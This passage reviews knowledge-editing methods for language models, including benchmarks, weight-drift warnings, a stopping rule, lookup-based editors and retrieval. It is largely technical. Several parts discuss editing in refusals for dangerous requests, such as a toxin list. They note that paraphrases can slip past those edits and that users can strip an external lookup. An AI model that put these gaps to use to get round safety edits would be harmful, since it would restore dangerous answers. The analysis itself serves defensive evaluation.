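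Pohl and colleagues ran six sets of language tasks on models with between 1 and 2,048 edits in a batch, and most scores barely differed from those of the unedited model. The exceptions were HellaSwag and LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage. Edits also tended to work less well as the batch grew, and the ranking of the editing methods changed. Methods that placed the new facts in the prompt did better with small batches on some benchmarks, while MEMIT lost less accuracy as the batches grew. A trial with 16 edits may therefore favour a method that is not the best choice for 2,000.

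On a small test, a loss of two percentage points could be chance. Counting the individual answers that changed is more sensitive. If 30 of 200 answers went from right to wrong and 26 went from wrong to right, the score falls by only two points, but 56 answers changed.

Edited models need separate safety tests. Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises toxic statements. Scores got worse after only dozens of edits, even in models with safety training. With many methods, scores improved again at 100 edits, when several of the models had lost much of their general ability. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without an ability score. Neither benchmark tests refusals, so a safety team would also need to try dangerous requests that the original model refused.

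### Early warnings in the weights

Weight norm and leakage take little compute to measure after every update, because neither requires the model to generate text. Lin and colleagues tracked the correlation between the edited and original weights of Llama-2-7B during a run of ROME edits. The correlation stayed close to 1 while there were fewer than 15 edits, then fell markedly. Scores on most ability tests were still normal after 10 edits but had dropped by the 20th.

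The total weight norm can be slow to reveal such a change. Suppose an update Δ is unrelated to the original weights W, and let ρ = ‖Δ‖/‖W‖. The correlation is then about

1/√(1 + ρ²)

and the norm grows by a factor of √(1 + ρ²). At a correlation of 0.9, the accumulated change is 48 percent as large as the original matrix, but the total norm has risen by only 11 percent. It is therefore better to track the norm of Δ itself.

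The behavioural tests are still needed alongside these measurements, because layer 25 kept a relatively high correlation in the same experiments, yet editing it ruined the model's writing. Leakage is also measured only on the sampled keys, so a safety team should include keys from requests that the model must keep refusing.

### A stopping rule

It helps to decide how much damage is acceptable before editing begins. When the batch-equivalent update made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, 91.3 percent of them worked and 870 failed. The next table shows the intermediate results as counts.

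| Edits | Success rate | Failures so far | Failures added per 100 new edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 12 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 97.6% | 48 | 3.6 |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 215 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 870 | 13.1 |

The last column includes old edits that stopped working, so it shows the full effect of adding more edits. For trivia, 870 wrong answers out of 10,000 edits may be acceptable. A team might stop when 100 new edits add more than ten failures, which would happen here somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 edits.

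For safety, the count has to be per requirement. The earlier example of 20 toxins with 40 prompts each makes 800 edits. At a failure rate of 8.7 percent, about 70 of them would fail. If the failures were independent, the chance that all 40 prompts for one toxin worked would be

0.913⁴⁰ = 0.026

so about 19 of the 20 toxins would have at least one prompt that still got a dangerous answer. If failures clustered on a few toxins, fewer would be affected. For a 95 percent chance that the whole list works, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 16,000.

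A small sample can't establish a failure rate that low. If all 300 tested prompts succeed, a safety team can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. The team should therefore test every listed prompt and treat any failure as a reason not to release the model.

Unlisted wordings are a bigger problem. After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, only 49 percent worked on paraphrases. A team can estimate this risk by testing several thousand rewordings that it didn't use for editing. If 3,000 of them all pass, the failure rate for similar rewordings is probably below 0.1 percent. Attackers will look for rewordings unlike the tested ones, so their success rate could be much higher.

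The same rule needs limits on side effects, such as the number of harmless neighbouring prompts that the model starts refusing. If an update crosses any limit, the team should go back to the last version that passed. It can then drop some edits, change the method, or store edits outside the edited matrix.

### How a lookup decides that an edit applies

External storage leaves the original weights unchanged and checks each prompt against a record of the edits. The difficulty is then recognising when an edit applies, rather than keeping the edits from interfering with each other.

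| Method | An edit applies if | Effect on the layer | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | The input is within a set distance of a stored key | Replaces the output | Grows with each edit |
| WISE | An edited copy of the weights reacts differently enough from the original | Uses the copy | One extra matrix |
| MEMOIR | The input's strongest components overlap enough with those of a stored prompt | Adds output from part of a second matrix | One extra matrix and a short record per edit |
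| HoReN | The cosine with a stored key exceeds a threshold | Adds a stored vector | Grows with each edit |

GRACE preserves the model's other behavior well but misses many paraphrases of the edited prompts. After 100 edits to Llama-2-7B, Lin and colleagues found no change on any of eight ability tests. The edited model scored 99.8 percent on the edited prompts and 30.2 percent on rewordings of them. A larger distance threshold would catch more rewordings but would also apply edits to unrelated prompts.

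This threshold probably explains why published scores for GRACE differ so much. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, GRACE scored 37 percent on paraphrases in Wang and colleagues' tests and 2 percent in the HoReN experiments. Wang and colleagues tried three thresholds, up to ten times the default, and reported the best result.

WISE gives the edited answer to paraphrases almost as often as to the original prompts, but many of its edits fail on both. It trains different groups of edits on random parts of a copy of the original weight matrix, then merges the results. All the edits still end up in one matrix, so they can interfere with each other much as they would in the original weights.

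MEMOIR reduces this interference by selecting a set of columns for each edit. It averages the layer's input over the prompt, subtracts the average for unrelated prompts, and finds the 4,096 largest of the 14,336 components in Llama-3-8B. A fixed shuffle then maps their positions to the columns that the edit may change. Similar prompts share many of their largest components, so they select many of the same columns.

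At run time, MEMOIR finds the stored prompt with the most similar selection of columns. If at least 40 percent of the selected columns match, it uses that edit's columns. Otherwise it switches off the extra matrix. Two random selections of this size would share about 29 percent of their columns, so the threshold is somewhat above chance. That overlap between unrelated edits may be why accuracy still falls as the list grows. When Wang and colleagues removed the lookup and always used the extra matrix, specificity after 1,000 edits fell from 100 to 68 percent.

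HoReN is closest to the linear memory, since it compares keys by their cosine. It rescales the prompt's vector q to length 1 and forms a weighted average m of the stored keys, with most of the weight on the most similar ones. After rescaling m to length 1, it moves the vector a tenth of the way:

q → 0.9 q + 0.1 m, rescaled to length 1

If the cosine similarity between the new vector and the nearest key exceeds a threshold (0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B), HoReN adds the value stored with that key.

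In the HoReN experiments, comparing directions instead of distances raised success on paraphrases from 7 to 33 percent after 1,000 edits. Adding the move towards the stored keys raised it to 93 percent. This second gain is surprisingly large, because even if m points exactly at the right key, the move only lowers the original cosine a prompt needs from 0.85 to about 0.82. Most paraphrases must have been very close to the threshold, so slightly lowering the threshold instead might work almost as well.

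For refusals, lookups such as GRACE and HoReN have an advantage over a single matrix because they apply only the best match. A harmless prompt that overlaps slightly with 100 refusal keys triggers none of them, whereas in a linear memory those small overlaps would add up. But a harmless prompt that is very close to one refusal key still gets that refusal at full strength.

### Scores and costs at large scale

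Wang and colleagues extended their comparison to 15,000 ZsRE edits on Llama-3-8B, made one at a time. The table gives their results in percent.

| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 99 | 28 | 100 |
| WISE | 43 | 41 | 100 |
| AlphaEdit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| MEMOIR | 87 | 78 | 98 |

MEMOIR offered the best balance, but it still failed on 1,950 of 15,000 edits (13 percent). The comparison doesn't establish which approach stores more, because it leaves out the batch-equivalent update, which handles long runs of single edits better than AlphaEdit.

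HoReN has the longest test of the four methods, with 50,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B. After these edits, efficacy was still above 99 percent and generality above 91 percent, but specificity had fallen from 100 to 89 percent. Each new key gives unrelated prompts another chance to match by accident, and this loss corresponds to each key matching roughly two in every million unrelated prompts. A lookup therefore has a capacity limit too, set by false matches instead of crosstalk. On WikiBigEdit, where the test questions are close to the edits, specificity was already down to 65 percent after 1,000 edits.

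Fang and colleagues also measured the cost of 1,000 edits on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Time per edit | Time per query | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4.0 s | 30 ms | 0 |
| WISE | 1.7 s | 30 ms | 58.7 million |
| GRACE | 1.7 s | 100 ms | 4.1 million |
| HoReN | 1.7 s | 100 ms | 4.1 million |

The parameter counts for GRACE and HoReN leave out the keys, which would roughly double the counts. With keys included, HoReN needs more memory than WISE after about 7,000 edits. At 50,000 edits, it needs about 400 million numbers, or 5 percent of the model's size. MEMOIR's extra matrix is as large as WISE's. Its record of selected columns adds 14,336 bits per edit, or about 27 megabytes for 15,000 edits.

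### The argument that weight edits damage fragile directions

Ren and colleagues argue that the trouble with weight editing goes deeper than any particular formula. Their theory concerns the vectors that a layer produces. These vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Collect n such vectors, subtract their mean, and let σ be the singular value for one direction. The typical signal along that direction is then σ/√n. If an edit changes the output by c along it, the relative change is

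R = √n |c| / σ

The same change therefore looks much larger along a weak direction. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest singular value was 4,922 and the smallest was 0.0000385, a ratio of 128 million. If successive edits push in the same direction, R grows in proportion to the number of edits. Ren and colleagues add that the weak directions shift during long sequences, which could make the damage worse than this calculation predicts.

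Their measurements partly support the theory. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the largest relative changes were along weak directions. Even a single edit often produced a change larger than the normal signal in many of these directions. Efficacy tended to be lower when R was larger, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant. Damage and R would both tend to rise as edits accumulate, so the correlations don't show that one causes the other.

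A large relative change along a weak direction may also be harmless. If an edit raises the normal signal from 0.00001 to 0.0001, R is large, but the output of later layers may hardly change. The effect depends on how strongly those layers respond to that direction, which R doesn't measure. The smallest singular values are also uncertain. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic resolves about one part in ten million, so if the researchers used it, a ratio of 128 million could largely reflect rounding errors. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

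### Simple retrieval against weight editing

Ren and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence than the theory. They tested weight-editing methods including ROME, MEMIT, PMET, RECT and AlphaEdit, along with WISE and GRACE. They also tested SCR, a retrieval method that keeps the edits as text and adds relevant ones to the prompt. The models wrote their own answers, and another language model judged whether the meaning was right.

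SCR beat every weight-editing method tested. The table shows results, in percent, for sequential ZsRE edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. "Use in reasoning" covers questions that depend on the new fact, such as the reverse relation.

| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity | Use in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
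| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 8 | 7.6 |
| WISE | 2 | 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| GRACE | 38 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The unedited model's specificity is only 15.5 percent, so SCR and GRACE did as little harm as this test can detect. SCR's largest advantage may be on questions that build on an edit, because the model can reason with a fact in its prompt, whereas a weight edit mostly changes its response to particular keys. On a dataset of events, where one change affects several people and attributes, most weight-editing methods performed poorly even with a single edit.

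AlphaEdit did much better on Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary chat model, with 69.5 percent efficacy and 55.5 percent generality on ZsRE. It also kept the reasoning model's scores on mathematics and other tasks close to normal after 100 edits. That second result is hard to reconcile with the paper's broader claim that weight editing consistently damages core abilities. The comparison didn't include the batch-equivalent update or BetaEdit. Ren and colleagues say their results are not a reason to reject weight editing altogether.

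Retrieval can also do harm. Pohl and colleagues tested a simpler version that always added the four nearest edits to the prompt, even when none was relevant. On GPT-J, it matched MEMIT on ZsRE and slightly beat it on CounterFact when the model wrote its own answers. But it disrupted performance on HellaSwag and LAMBADA more than MEMIT did, so SCR's selectiveness is probably important to its success.

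### When weight edits are still worth using

A weight edit adds no work at run time. In the HoReN comparison, the model edited with AlphaEdit answered in 30 milliseconds, while models with a growing lookup took 100 milliseconds. Retrieval also makes prompts longer. Ren and colleagues found that no method was fast at both editing and answering. For a service that handles millions of requests, a slow edit may take less total time than a small delay on every answer.

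Anyone who copies a model also gets the edits made to its weights, without having to install a database or a modified layer. This matters for safety edits in downloadable models, because a user could remove an external lookup by not loading it. A text store may also contain the information it is meant to hide, such as the names attached to private data. But external edits are easier to inspect and withdraw, so they suit a company that runs the model on its own servers.

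A team could combine the two approaches by keeping the successful edits in the weights and putting only the failures in a lookup. For the Qwen3-8B list, the lookup would hold 870 entries instead of 10,000, leaving fewer keys that a harmless prompt could match by accident. Every prompt would still have to go through the lookup, and anyone who copied only the weights would get a model without those 870 edits.
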